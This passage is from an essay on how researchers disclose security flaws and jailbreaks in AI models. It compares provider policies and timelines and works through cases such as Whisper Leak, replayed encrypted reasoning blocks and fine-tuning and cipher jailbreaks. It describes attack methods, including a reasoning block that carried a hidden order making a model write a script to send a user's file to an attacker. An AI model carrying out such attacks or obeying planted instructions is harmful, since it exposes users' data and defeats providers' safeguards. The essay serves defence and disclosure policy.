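She can still propose a date. Anthropic's 2025 policy asks her to include any plans for public disclosure in her report, so she can write that she intends to present the work on a certain day and ask Anthropic to confirm that this is acceptable. She might be reluctant to mention publication because both companies forbid threats and require reports to be unconditional, but she isn't demanding anything in return for her silence.

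Providers have a legitimate reason to want control over when a finding is published, since only they can see whether a fix has reached all their servers. That would justify a short extension when a repair is nearly finished, but not letting a company that never answers keep a finding private forever.

### How long do AI companies give everyone else?

Anthropic and OpenAI also use their models to find flaws in other people's software, and each has a policy for reporting them. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut its window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The change applies to reports it sends on or after January 1, 2027.

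Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic reports to others. It leaves flaws that researchers report to Anthropic to the older policy, which has no fixed disclosure period.

| Policy | Who has to fix the flaw | Time before publication | If there is no fix by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Any vendor | 45 days | CERT/CC normally publishes |
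| Project Zero | Any vendor | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Project Zero publishes |
| Anthropic, outbound | Other vendors and open-source maintainers | 30 or 45 days from January 2027 | Anthropic aims to publish, but may allow 14 more days |
| OpenAI, outbound | Other vendors and open-source maintainers | No fixed period | OpenAI usually waits for consent |
| OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules | OpenAI | OpenAI aims to authorize release within 90 days | The researcher waits |
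| Anthropic's rules for researchers | Anthropic | No fixed period | The researcher waits |

From January, a volunteer who maintains an open-source program will normally have 30 days to fix a serious flaw that Anthropic finds, while Anthropic will have no deadline to fix a serious flaw that a researcher finds in Anthropic's servers. There are some reasons to treat the cases differently. Anthropic tries to send a patch with its reports, and people who run open-source software need to hear about a flaw so that they can install the fix. But a company with paid security staff and direct control of its servers should find a deadline easier to meet than a volunteer does.

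Anthropic has also allowed more time in practice than its stated deadlines. In November 2026, it was still withholding details of serious flaws that it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier, which is over three times its new 30-day deadline (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). It gave those maintainers another 30 days.

Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes flaws in other companies' products only with the vendor's consent, much as it asks researchers to get its consent before publishing flaws in its own. But it reserves the right to publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, or the vendor can't be reached or has not acted diligently. OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules gave researchers no such exceptions. Adding them would let researchers warn the public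 when OpenAI failed to act, while leaving ordinary cases to the company's judgment.

OpenAI and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from AI's growing ability to find flaws. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) predicted that models would find more bugs, and more complicated ones that might take longer to repair, so it left its disclosure timelines open-ended. Anthropic argued 17 months later that models can help write the repairs, and that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

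A recent case supports both of them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of private work in 2026 on two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The security firm Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both. The repair needed a lot of coordination, and the flaws were hard to keep secret, though luckily the second finder was a security company. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in the plan it published afterward, asked maintainers and researchers how long disclosure windows should run.

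### How much does a shorter window reduce the risk?

A simple calculation shows why rediscovery matters so much. Suppose that other people find a flaw at an average rate of *r* per day. The chance that nobody finds it on a given day is about 1 − *r*, so the chance that nobody finds it for *T* days in a row is about (1 − *r*)^*T*, which is close to e^(−*rT*). The chance that at least one other person finds it is therefore:

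1 − e^(−*rT*)

The rates in this table are invented for illustration:

| Average rate of rediscovery | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One finder per 300 days | 10% | 14% | 18% | 26% |
| One finder per 60 days | 39% | 53% | 63% | 78% |

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery by 16 percentage points at the slower rate and by 38 points at the faster rate. But a 30-day window at the faster rate is still riskier than a 90-day window at the slower one. If AI made rediscovery five times as fast, a vendor would need to fix the flaw within 18 days to keep the risk at the old 26%.

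The calculation should also start when someone first finds the flaw, not when the vendor hears about it. The ChatGPT flaw went unpublished for 140 days after Nasr's team found it. At the slower rate, counting 140 days instead of 90 raises the chance of rediscovery from 26% to 37%.

Rediscovery does harm mainly when the second finder is malicious. If one in ten finders is malicious, the chance that a malicious person finds the flaw within 60 days is only about 10%, even at the faster rate. Suppose the repair takes 60 days no matter what the researcher does. If she publishes on day 30, the shorter deadline makes customers less safe, because every attacker can read about the flaw during the second month.

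A shorter deadline therefore helps mainly if it makes the vendor work faster. Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often. These examples are encouraging, but the team chose them itself, and much else about software security changed over those years.

Nobody knows the real rates, either. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but publishes no figure with its new policy, and Project Zero publishes none either. Discoveries also tend to cluster in time, which the formula does not account for. When a better model comes out, thousands of people can run the same search in the same week. Discoveries can also cluster when several groups work on the same research topic, as when Finlayson's group measured the width of GPT-3.5 during Carlini's disclosure window.

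The rate probably also depends on the kind of flaw. AI agents are good at finding bugs in code they can read, but outsiders can't read the code on a provider's servers, so to look for an account bug they have to probe the live service, where the provider may notice them. A flaw in an API's design or a model's behavior is much easier to find because any paying customer can see it. Several people noticed the repeated-word behavior within about a month of Nasr's team.

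### Do hosted services need less time?

Ninety days is usually enough for an ordinary server bug, because the provider can apply the fix itself as soon as it is ready. A vendor of installed software may have to fix several old versions and wait for its monthly release. Project Zero introduced its 14-day extension partly because vendors' scheduled releases sometimes fell just after the deadline. Attackers also get no patch to analyze when the software is hosted, so there is little reason to delay publication another month once the fix is in place.

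Thirty days should be enough to fix most of these bugs, and a longer window mostly gives the provider time to avoid embarrassment. A provider should stop a leak of customers' conversations within days.

The main exception is a model that runs in more than one place. The Decoder's test suggests that OpenAI's change protected OpenAI's own customers before it protected Microsoft's. An outsider can't see which companies run copies of a model, so she should ask the provider for a list when she reports the flaw, and check the main services for it before she publishes.

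Checking a fix can be difficult. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero and vendors often have to exchange several messages to agree on whether a bug is fixed, and that the problem is worst for code that never reaches users. This is partly why the team now publishes on a fixed day regardless. A researcher can repeat her attack on a hosted model, but a few failures are weak evidence of a fix. An attack that works 20% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, even if the provider has changed nothing. She would need 21 failures in a row to bring that below 1%. Her permission to test should therefore last until she has checked the repair.

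A leak in the design of an API may take longer to repair, because customers' programs depend on the feature that leaks. OpenAI's change to logit bias in March 2024 broke some of its customers' programs overnight. With more notice, those customers could have adapted, but the notice might have told attackers where to look. If the provider can switch off or limit the feature for a while, the leak doesn't need to stay secret while the provider designs a replacement. If customers can't do without the feature, 90 days is reasonable.

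Flaws in the model itself are the hardest to fit into any window. Within days, a provider can block requests to repeat a word forever, but the model still contains the text it memorized, and another prompt may bring it out. Removing the text could mean training a new model, which may take longer than the 60 days that Transluce's disclosure policy allows, or even 90 days.

The older policies allow for slow repairs. CERT/CC gives more time when a standard has to change, and Anthropic's new outbound policy makes a similar exception for critical infrastructure. Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, although by July 2025 it had granted extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. A comparable case for an AI model would be a flaw that could seriously hurt people and that no filter or temporary restriction can contain. Even then, the provider should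 have to explain the delay and name a new date, because otherwise it could use retraining to justify almost any wait.

Publishing an unfixed flaw is also more dangerous when the flaw is in a hosted model. Project Zero's reports normally describe one part of a longer attack, but anyone with an account could have typed the prompt Nasr's team discovered. Customers can't install a workaround on somebody else's server, so their only protection may be to stop using the model. If the provider misses the deadline, the researcher can publish the type of flaw, the evidence for it and the provider's response, but hold back the working prompt.

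Nasr's team published its prompt after 90 days. By then OpenAI had blocked the attack on its own service, but the model probably still contained the memorized text. The researchers considered publication safe and wanted to warn other companies against training models on private data. They were right not to wait for a new model, because those companies were deciding at the time whether to train on such data. But they could have tried the prompt on Azure before publishing it, which would have taken almost no effort.

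## What happens when many providers are affected or a report is dismissed?

A flaw in one provider's API often affects several others, because providers copy each other's features so that customers can switch easily, and they sell one another's models through their clouds. The researcher then has to deal with several companies, which may fix the flaw at different speeds or disagree about whether it is a flaw.

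### Why tell every company at once?

In multi-party disclosure, the finder notifies all the affected companies at about the same time and agrees with them on a single date for going public. A company that hears early gets a head start on its rivals, and its fix can reveal the flaw. OpenAI's customers noticed the change to logit bias as soon as it happened, and an attacker who understood the reason could have tried the same attack on another provider. A shared date also keeps one company from announcing its fix while another's customers are still exposed.

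The main drawback of telling many providers about a vulnerability is that more people know the secret. If each company had an independent 2% chance of leaking it before the public date, the chance of at least one leak would be about 20% with 11 companies and 43% with 28. The companies handling Meltdown and Spectre had agreed to publish on January 9, 2018, but outsiders worked out much of the flaws from public changes to Linux, and the details came out on January 3.

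Providers' own rules can also make it risky to warn other providers. Anthropic, for example, bans telling third parties about a flaw, so someone who reports a shared flaw to Anthropic and then warns Google could lose her safe harbor. She should tell Anthropic in her first message that she is notifying other providers, and describe to each company only what she found in its own service.

### Whisper Leak

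*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes a flaw that affected most of the industry. Someone watching a customer's internet connection could often tell what the customer was asking a chatbot about, even though the connection was encrypted.

Most chatbots send an answer as they write it, a token or a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the text in each piece but not its length, because the encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Suppose the fixed amount is 80 bytes and an eavesdropper sees pieces of 83, 88 and 82 bytes. She knows that the text in them was 3, 8 and 2 bytes long. She can also time the gaps between pieces. Answers about the same subject tend to share phrases, so a program trained on enough examples can learn to recognize the subject from the lengths and gaps. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi could do this.

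McDonald and Bar Or tested the idea on one subject, whether money laundering is legal. They used an AI model to help write 100 versions of the question and sent each version 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only their own traffic. Then they trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training.

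They repeated this for 28 models. The table gives the scores of the best detector for each provider's models. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%.

| Provider | Models tested | Detector's score | Fix recorded by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 97–99% | August |
| xAI | 2 | 99–100% | August |
| Mistral | 2 | 100% | September |
| Microsoft | 6 | 77–100% | October |
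| Alibaba | 2 | 99% | — |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 98–99% | — |
| Groq | 2 | 98–100% | — |
| Lambda | 2 | 98% | — |
| Anthropic | 1 | 91% | — |
| Google | 3 | 82–84% | — |
| Amazon | 2 | 71–78% | — |

A real eavesdropper would see far more unrelated conversations than the test contained, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results at a ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations to every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that a detector could catch a fifth of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

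That projection is fragile. For OpenAI's o1-mini, catching 50% of the target conversations instead of 20% cuts the share of correct alarms from 100% to 10.5%. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce exactly that drop. The test is strong evidence that the leak exists, but much weaker evidence that a government could use it to pick out one conversation in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these figures conservatively, though they also expect an attacker with more data to do better.

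Nearly every provider writes answers one token at a time, sends them immediately and uses encryption that preserves length. The leak comes from this combination, not from one company's easily corrected mistake. Providers can add random filler to each piece, send several tokens together, or mix in fake pieces, which doubles or triples the traffic. In the paper's main comparison, each of these lowered the detector's score by only about four or five percentage points. The fixes in the table therefore reduced the leak without closing it, though McDonald and Bar Or thought the filler probably removed the practical risk for now.

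### Five months and four fixes

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025 and published in November. They write that they notified 28 providers, but their results cover 28 models from 11 providers, so 28 may be the number of models they tested. They thank Meta for its help, so they did contact at least one company whose own service they had not tested.

Four companies made fixes. Some others declined, for reasons the paper summarizes only as "various rationales," and several never answered despite repeated attempts to reach them. The paper doesn't name the companies in either group, so a customer of one of the other seven providers in the table can see that no fix is recorded, but not whether the company refused, ignored the report or was still working on it. After five months of notice, it would have been fair to name the companies that declined or didn't answer. Doing so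 would have helped customers choose a provider and given those companies a reason to act.

A strict 90-day window would have expired in August or September, before Microsoft's fix. The extra time protected Microsoft's customers but didn't help people using a service that had already refused to fix the flaw. If those people had known about it, they could have partly protected themselves. For example, a business using an API can usually request the whole answer at once, which removes the pattern of small pieces. When some companies refuse to fix a flaw and customers have a workaround, the finder should set a date that suits the companies making a real effort, then publish for everyone.

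Both researchers worked at Microsoft, whose security response center helped notify the other vendors. Its contacts probably got the report read at companies that might have ignored researchers they didn't know. But Microsoft's involvement also meant that it knew about an unfixed flaw in its competitors' products, and it was the last of the four named companies to fix the flaw in its own.

The remedy was already known from an earlier attack. In March 2024, the internet company Cloudflare added random filler to its AI products after other researchers showed that token lengths could be used to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. According to McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and Microsoft added similar filler only after the Whisper Leak report, more than a year after the earlier attack was published.

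### A report that two companies turned away

The encrypted reasoning blocks that Panfilov's team decoded in 2026 had already been the subject of a report that spring. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes coming across them during a weekend project. He wondered what would happen if he copied a block from one conversation into another.

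OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both accepted the copied blocks, even from a different account. Green concluded that each company probably protected all its customers' reasoning with a single key. In one test, a social security number that a model had reasoned about on one account appeared in a new conversation on another. But when he told the model to keep a secret, it mostly did, even after he moved the block. He suspected that the right prompt would reveal the secret, but he couldn't find one.

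Green found a second leak. He could ask a model to do a long calculation if one bit of a secret was 1 and a short one if it was 0, then read the bit from how long the model took. Better encryption would not stop this, because the model's behavior reveals the secret.

In May 2026, Green reported both findings to the companies through their bug bounties. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce his report, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in either finding, though it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green called this reasonable, took the two replies as permission to publish, and wrote a blog post in which he hoped someone else would get further.

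Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that the providers had acknowledged no security implications, which describes two different replies as if they were one. The difference matters to a researcher deciding what to do next, because OpenAI had not denied that the flaw could be serious.

### What the second report added

Green's post inspired Panfilov's team to look for the missing step. The team moved blocks from each company's strongest models to weaker ones, which were much easier to prompt into writing out the contents. It also found that Google's API had the same flaw. Green mentions reports only to OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google may not have heard about the problem in May.

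Panfilov and colleagues tested the method on 120 programming problems per model. For all three companies, the recovered text typically had the same number of tokens as the hidden reasoning the customer had paid for. They then demonstrated four kinds of harm:

- **Copying a model.** A competitor could train its own model on the recovered reasoning, a practice called distillation. The team estimated that decoding 10,000 pieces of reasoning would cost about $720.
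- **Exposing private data.** This is what the team's scan of public sessions showed.
- **Getting around refusals.** A model asked about stealing cars gave a harmless answer, but its hidden reasoning discussed the methods.
- **Planting instructions.** In a test, a block carried a hidden order into an unrelated conversation, and the model wrote a script that would send the user's presentation to an attacker.

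The last three affect customers as well as the companies' trade secrets. The team told all three providers before publishing. The providers acknowledged the report, and the attack then stopped working. They mostly tied each block to the conversation and the model that had produced it. Green had recommended in his post that providers stop blocks from working across conversations and accounts.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, says OpenAI received the second report in August, and the paper was public by August 11. If both dates are right, the companies had less than two weeks before publication. That would be a short time for a repair that might break customers' programs, but they finished it in time.

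### Attackers had found it too

OpenAI had seen a similar attack before the second report arrived:

- **May 2026:** Green reports that blocks work in other conversations and accounts.
- **July 1:** OpenAI sees the first signs of people extracting hidden reasoning.
- **Early July:** Panfilov's team runs its tests.
- **July 24–25:** OpenAI sees 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users.
- **July 28:** With the number of suspicious users at 15,000, OpenAI stops the campaign.
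- **August:** Panfilov's team reports the flaw and publishes.

According to Johnson, the attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out. Green had reported the same replay but lacked a working prompt, which the attackers had. OpenAI blamed people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI for the core of the campaign but published no evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stressed that nobody had broken the company's encryption or got into stored conversations. That is true but not very reassuring, since the attackers could read the reasoning without doing either.

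If OpenAI had tied blocks to their conversations in May, this method would not have worked in July. The company can fairly reply that Green had not proved much harm and that a change would have had drawbacks. Blocks that work with several models let a customer switch models mid-task. When Anthropic later tightened its rules on edited conversations, it warned developers that discarding blocks could make the model produce many more tokens, which customers pay for. Even so, Green's report deserved an engineer's attention before anyone had a working attack, because it identified a protection that did not do what the companies had built it to do.

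Nobody outside the campaign knows whether the attackers read Green's post. They may have found the method themselves, and several readers of the August paper told its authors that they had used similar techniques.

The August repairs also stopped one attack without ending the problem. In October, a security firm called Xint reported another way to move reasoning between OpenAI's models, through the feature that shortens long conversations (Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*). Anthropic announced that month that attackers were still extracting reasoning tokens, but 10 to 100 times fewer than before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei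 (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). O'Shei objects that the companies' repairs also hide reasoning that customers need to see to notice when an agent is going wrong.

### What should a researcher do after a dismissal?

A researcher whose report is dismissed should first find out why. If the company couldn't reproduce the behavior, she should send better instructions, and if it saw no security problem, she should provide evidence of harm.

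Green's difficulty with OpenAI is common with language models. He found that after accepting a copied block, the models only occasionally revealed what was in it. If an effect appears in 3% of attempts, a tester who tries 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing it. The researcher should send her scripts with the first report, along with the model version, the dates, the number of attempts, and how many of them showed the effect.

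To convince Anthropic, Green would have needed to show that a stranger could read something secret. An invented password is enough of a secret for this test, and having a report dismissed doesn't give a researcher permission to use real customers' data.

If better evidence doesn't help, she can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. It can contact companies she has missed, and Google may have been missed in May. Its public notes also list each vendor's status, which would have supplied the information missing from the Whisper Leak paper. CERT/CC accepts reports about AI models, and in April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. But it can decline a case, it can't force a provider to fix anything, and Anthropic's ban on telling third parties also covers telling CERT/CC.

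The researcher can also publish. A company that sees no security problem has little reason to demand secrecy, but its reply may not count as the written permission its rules require. Green inferred permission, but a more cautious researcher would tell the company that she plans to publish on a certain date because it closed her report, and ask it to raise any objection by then. She should quote the company's reply accurately when she publishes.

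Green was right to publish. He had no working attack to reveal, both companies had responded, and his post led to the research that got the flaw fixed. It would have been even better if he had gotten OpenAI's response to his scripts first and had also told Google.

### Standard reports, wider bounties and a coordination center

Green and the Whisper Leak researchers each had to work out whom to tell and what to send. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposed a system that would do more of this work for researchers. Longpre and Appel summarize the system's three main parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

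The first is a standard AI Flaw Report. It identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates, and adds tags that help a company decide what to fix first. For a flaw in a model's answers, it also includes how often the bad answers occur. A form with fields for this information would have prompted Green to send his scripts and success rate at the start.

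Under the second part, providers would protect good-faith researchers from legal action and run flaw bounties that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could report anonymously and still talk to the company while it reproduced and fixed the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't support that.

The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would send one report to the center, which would pass it to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including the model's developers and the companies that host the model or build products on it. A popular model has many such companies, and an outsider usually can't list them all because companies don't always reveal whose model they use.

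Other organizations have since built parts of this. HackerOne's AI safe harbor offers legal language that providers can adopt, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers some flaws beyond ordinary security. Companies can also share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. OpenAI told the forum about the July campaign and warned that other companies' models had the same weakness, but Johnson does not report when. A warning in July could have let Anthropic and Google start working on the problem before the August report.

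Public registers also record AI flaws. One entry, the OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary of the news. It appeared on August 11, the day the research became widely known, so it could inform people about the flaw but was too late to help companies fix it beforehand.

Unlike any of these, CERT/CC accepts reports of unfixed flaws from outsiders and passes them to every affected company. It does this for software and has started to do it for AI.

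### Should one body hold everyone's unfixed flaws?

A center would help most with flaws like Whisper Leak. It could notify all companies, large and small, on the same day. Unlike Microsoft, it would not compete with the companies it warned. Its staff would learn which companies respond and could publish the record. A company might also take a report more seriously from a body it knows than from a stranger.

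But a collection of unfixed flaws in the most widely used AI models would be a very attractive target. Someone who broke in could learn in a day what would otherwise take many researchers months to find. Governments might want access too. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report flaws in many products to the government within two days, so warning Alibaba or DeepSeek about Whisper Leak could have meant telling a government that might use it. An American center could come under similar pressure from American agencies.

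The center would also have to choose whom to tell. Leaving out Chinese providers would leave their customers exposed, and those customers may be among the people most at risk from surveillance. Telling every provider could give details of the flaw to a company that would use them to attack the others. OpenAI accuses people working for Moonshot of such an attack. The sensible rule is to tell only companies whose own services have the flaw, and only what they need to fix it. Some risk would remain, because a company could use the details of its own flaw to attack a competitor with the same one.

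A center could also become a bottleneck. Panfilov's team got three companies to respond within days by contacting them directly, and an extra organization might have slowed that down. A center could also lose its funding, as the CVE catalog nearly lost its US government funding in April 2025. If the center closed suddenly, nobody would be responsible for its reports.

The risk of theft depends on how much information the center keeps. The researcher could encrypt the technical details separately for each company, so that the center stored only the names, the dates and a short description. But then the center couldn't check reports, so companies would receive more mistaken ones. As a compromise, a few staff could read each report, send it on, and delete the technical details once the companies confirm they have them.

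A center would also need a fixed publication date, or AI companies could delay fixes as software vendors did in CERT's early years. If the center sets a deadline and stores little information, the benefits probably outweigh the risks for flaws that several providers share. Researchers should still report an ordinary bug in one company's servers directly to that company, because sending the center a copy adds risk without any benefit.

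## Should jailbreaks be disclosed like software flaws?

The providers could fix the flaw in their encrypted reasoning blocks by tying each block to one conversation. Many jailbreaks have no comparable fix, and some are already circulating on public forums when a researcher starts to study them. In such cases, keeping the details private for 60 or 90 days may not protect anyone.

### When does waiting reduce harm?

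Delaying publication of a jailbreak after reporting it privately to the provider reduces harm if the provider can fix the flaw before publication, attackers don't already know the method, and publishing it would materially help them.

An invented example shows how much each condition matters. Suppose a few people know a jailbreak and use it for something harmful once a day, and publishing it would raise that to ten times a day until the provider fixed it. If the fix takes 20 days, publishing at once results in 200 harmful uses, and waiting for the fix results in 20. If the fix takes a year, publishing at once results in 3,650 and waiting 60 days results in 3,110, so the wait prevents only about 15% of them. If attackers already use the jailbreak ten times a day, the 60-day wait prevents none, and customers who might have switched to a safer model don't learn of the flaw during that time.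 Waiting looks even worse if publication would have made the provider fix the flaw sooner.

People in the field disagree about whether jailbreaks meet the first condition. Lent and colleagues point out that a flaw may be built into a model, so removing it would require prohibitively expensive retraining. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. Both sides can be right, because a filter may stop a known class of attack even if the model behind it would still answer. When a jailbreak helps people build weapons, blocking the known class justifies delaying public disclosure by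 a few weeks.

Open-weight models fail the first condition completely, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. But publication might still help attackers a lot. In that case, delaying publication achieves little, and the researcher can do more good by leaving the working prompt out of the paper.

Many other behavioral flaws don't meet the third condition. If a model flatters its users or gives bad advice to people in distress, a published study of the flaw is of almost no use to attackers, though it gives customers a reason to choose another product.

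### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a research lab and one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, accounted for these differences in a disclosure policy dated August 27, 2026. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, requires those who follow it to publish such a policy.

The first category is security vulnerabilities. These are reproducible flaws that people widely agree are undesirable, that malicious users could soon exploit for meaningful help, and that have a feasible, specific technical fix. The category includes ordinary server bugs. Transluce also includes a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses: severe ones that concern hacking or biology, and universal jailbreaks that people could use for such purposes. The category is broader than the providers' own bounties, which exclude ordinary jailbreaks.

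For these flaws, Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, it generally publishes within 60 days of that notice, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn companies that host the affected model and other developers whose models probably share the flaw.

Most of what Transluce finds falls into the second category, behavioral flaws, which include flattery, manipulation, deception, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. The lab decides case by case whether to publish these flaws and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime.

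The policy allows five exceptions:

- **Hazardous information.** Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, such as instructions for dangerous biological materials, and may tell the developer more than it tells the public.
- **Evaluation integrity.** It may keep some attack prompts back, so that it can later check whether a developer fixed the whole problem or only the published examples.
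- **Uncooperative developers.** It may skip the advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
- **Binding agreements.** A nondisclosure agreement may override the policy, though Transluce promises to follow its spirit as far as the agreement allows.
- **Privacy.** It may redact sensitive personal information.

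Transluce gives universal jailbreaks as an example of security vulnerabilities, but a universal jailbreak may have no specific fix, in which case it fails the third test. A strict reading of the definition would then put it in the category where the developer can't count on any notice. It is better to follow the example than the strict definition, because a developer needs warning most when the possible harm is severe.

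The exception for uncooperative developers gives companies a reason to adopt a safe harbor, but if a company refuses, publication without warning would harm its customers. Transluce could reduce that harm by withholding the working prompts. The exception for binding agreements matters for Transluce's work at OpenAI, which can request delays, so the 60-day limit is firmest when Transluce tests a model as an ordinary customer.

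### What researchers have done with their own findings

Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 language-security papers and found that none declared a disclosure, 41 did not discuss ethics at all, and 36% came without usable code. When researchers neither warn the company nor publish code, defenders have to rebuild the attack themselves, and well-motivated attackers will rebuild it anyway.

Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and say in the paper that they did so. For open-weight models, researchers should at least try to alert the developer or the site that hosts the files. They should release code when appropriate and explain why when they don't. If the code isn't fit to publish, they should consider whether the paper is. Lent and colleagues also say that disclosure is becoming harder in practice because reviewers expect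 experiments on more and more models, and each additional company means more personal correspondence.

The survey is a weak guide to jailbreak research today because it ends in 2024 and its search terms targeted other kinds of attack. Lent and colleagues feared that papers outside peer-reviewed venues might be much worse. But *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of 54 papers on AI systems that hack, found that all the coordinated disclosures in its sample came from preprints.

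Three more recent studies handled disclosure very differently.

*No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on fine-tuning services, which let customers train a provider's model further on their own examples. Providers screen those examples for harmful content. The researchers wrote examples that OpenAI's filter flagged no more often than ordinary data, and trained two commercial models on them. GPT-4o then answered 57% of a set of harmful requests, up from about 9%, and Claude 3 Haiku answered 72%, up from about 1%.

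The researchers told OpenAI on January 17, 2025, filed a formal security report six days later, and received a bounty on February 21. OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed a statement that the company understood the vulnerability and had given permission to publish. Neither statement mentions a fix. Still, advance notice suited this flaw well because the method was new, cost about $85 to use against GPT-4o, and exploited a service the providers controlled. The researchers may not have notified Amazon, since their account of the disclosure doesn't mention it, even though they attacked Haiku through Amazon's cloud.

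Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an independent researcher, did not notify providers about the jailbreaks reported in *ADVERSA*. An automated attacker held 15 conversations with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and four ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first message. The attacks presented harmful requests as academic or professional work. Owiredu-Ashley reasoned that such framings were already well known, so there was no new technical vulnerability to report.

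That is a good reason not to delay publication, but it doesn't justify keeping the findings from the companies. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts and two of the five test objectives because precise wording could help attackers. If the wording was risky enough to withhold from the public, it was also worth sending to the companies that could train a filter on it.

Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, tried to warn everyone and found it difficult. In this attack, the user and the model exchange messages in code, so a filter that looks for harmful text finds only gibberish. Rivasseau contacted three companies, with different results:

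- **Anthropic:** Rivasseau wrote to the company's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, without getting meaningful feedback. Rivasseau then emailed individual researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic papers. One replied and promised to pass a detailed report to the right teams.
- **OpenAI:** Rivasseau used the company's reporting form on May 20 and got useful replies within days.
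- **Google:** Rivasseau sent two reports through the Gemini app on May 20 and heard nothing.

Rivasseau published the paper that September without the code, which is to stay private until defenses make it useless. But the paper explains the method in enough detail that a capable reader could probably rebuild the code. Some of the companies may have acted in the meantime. By early June, one Gemini model was giving shorter and less harmful answers to the attack, and Anthropic had released a model whose reasoning customers could not switch off, the defense Rivasseau had recommended. Rivasseau hoped the report had contributed to Anthropic's decision but had no evidence that it had.

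### Notice first, or publication at once?

The argument for notifying the company before publishing a jailbreak is that publication can cause harm that can't be undone, while a researcher who waits can still publish later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, others can use it to collect dangerous information before the company blocks it, and can keep that information afterward. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them repair weapons and design explosives.

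This argument depends on somebody reading the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had explained, step by step, how to build a chemical weapon. The only reply was an automated message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's in-product feedback, but found it had a place to report a single bad answer and none to describe a method. The bounties that accept such reports require nondisclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want those agreements to cover the prompts and harmful answers, but to let researchers warn governments and other affected companies. They also want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period.

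One argument for publishing jailbreaks immediately is that many attackers already know about them. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares a well-known jailbreak to coercive control in human relationships, defends its own publication this way. It argues that jailbreaks spread freely among the people who make them but get little study elsewhere, so a paper is more likely to give defenders new ideas than to spread the attack. Publication also warns customers and smaller companies that researchers wouldn't think to contact, and it puts pressure on providers that ignore private reports.

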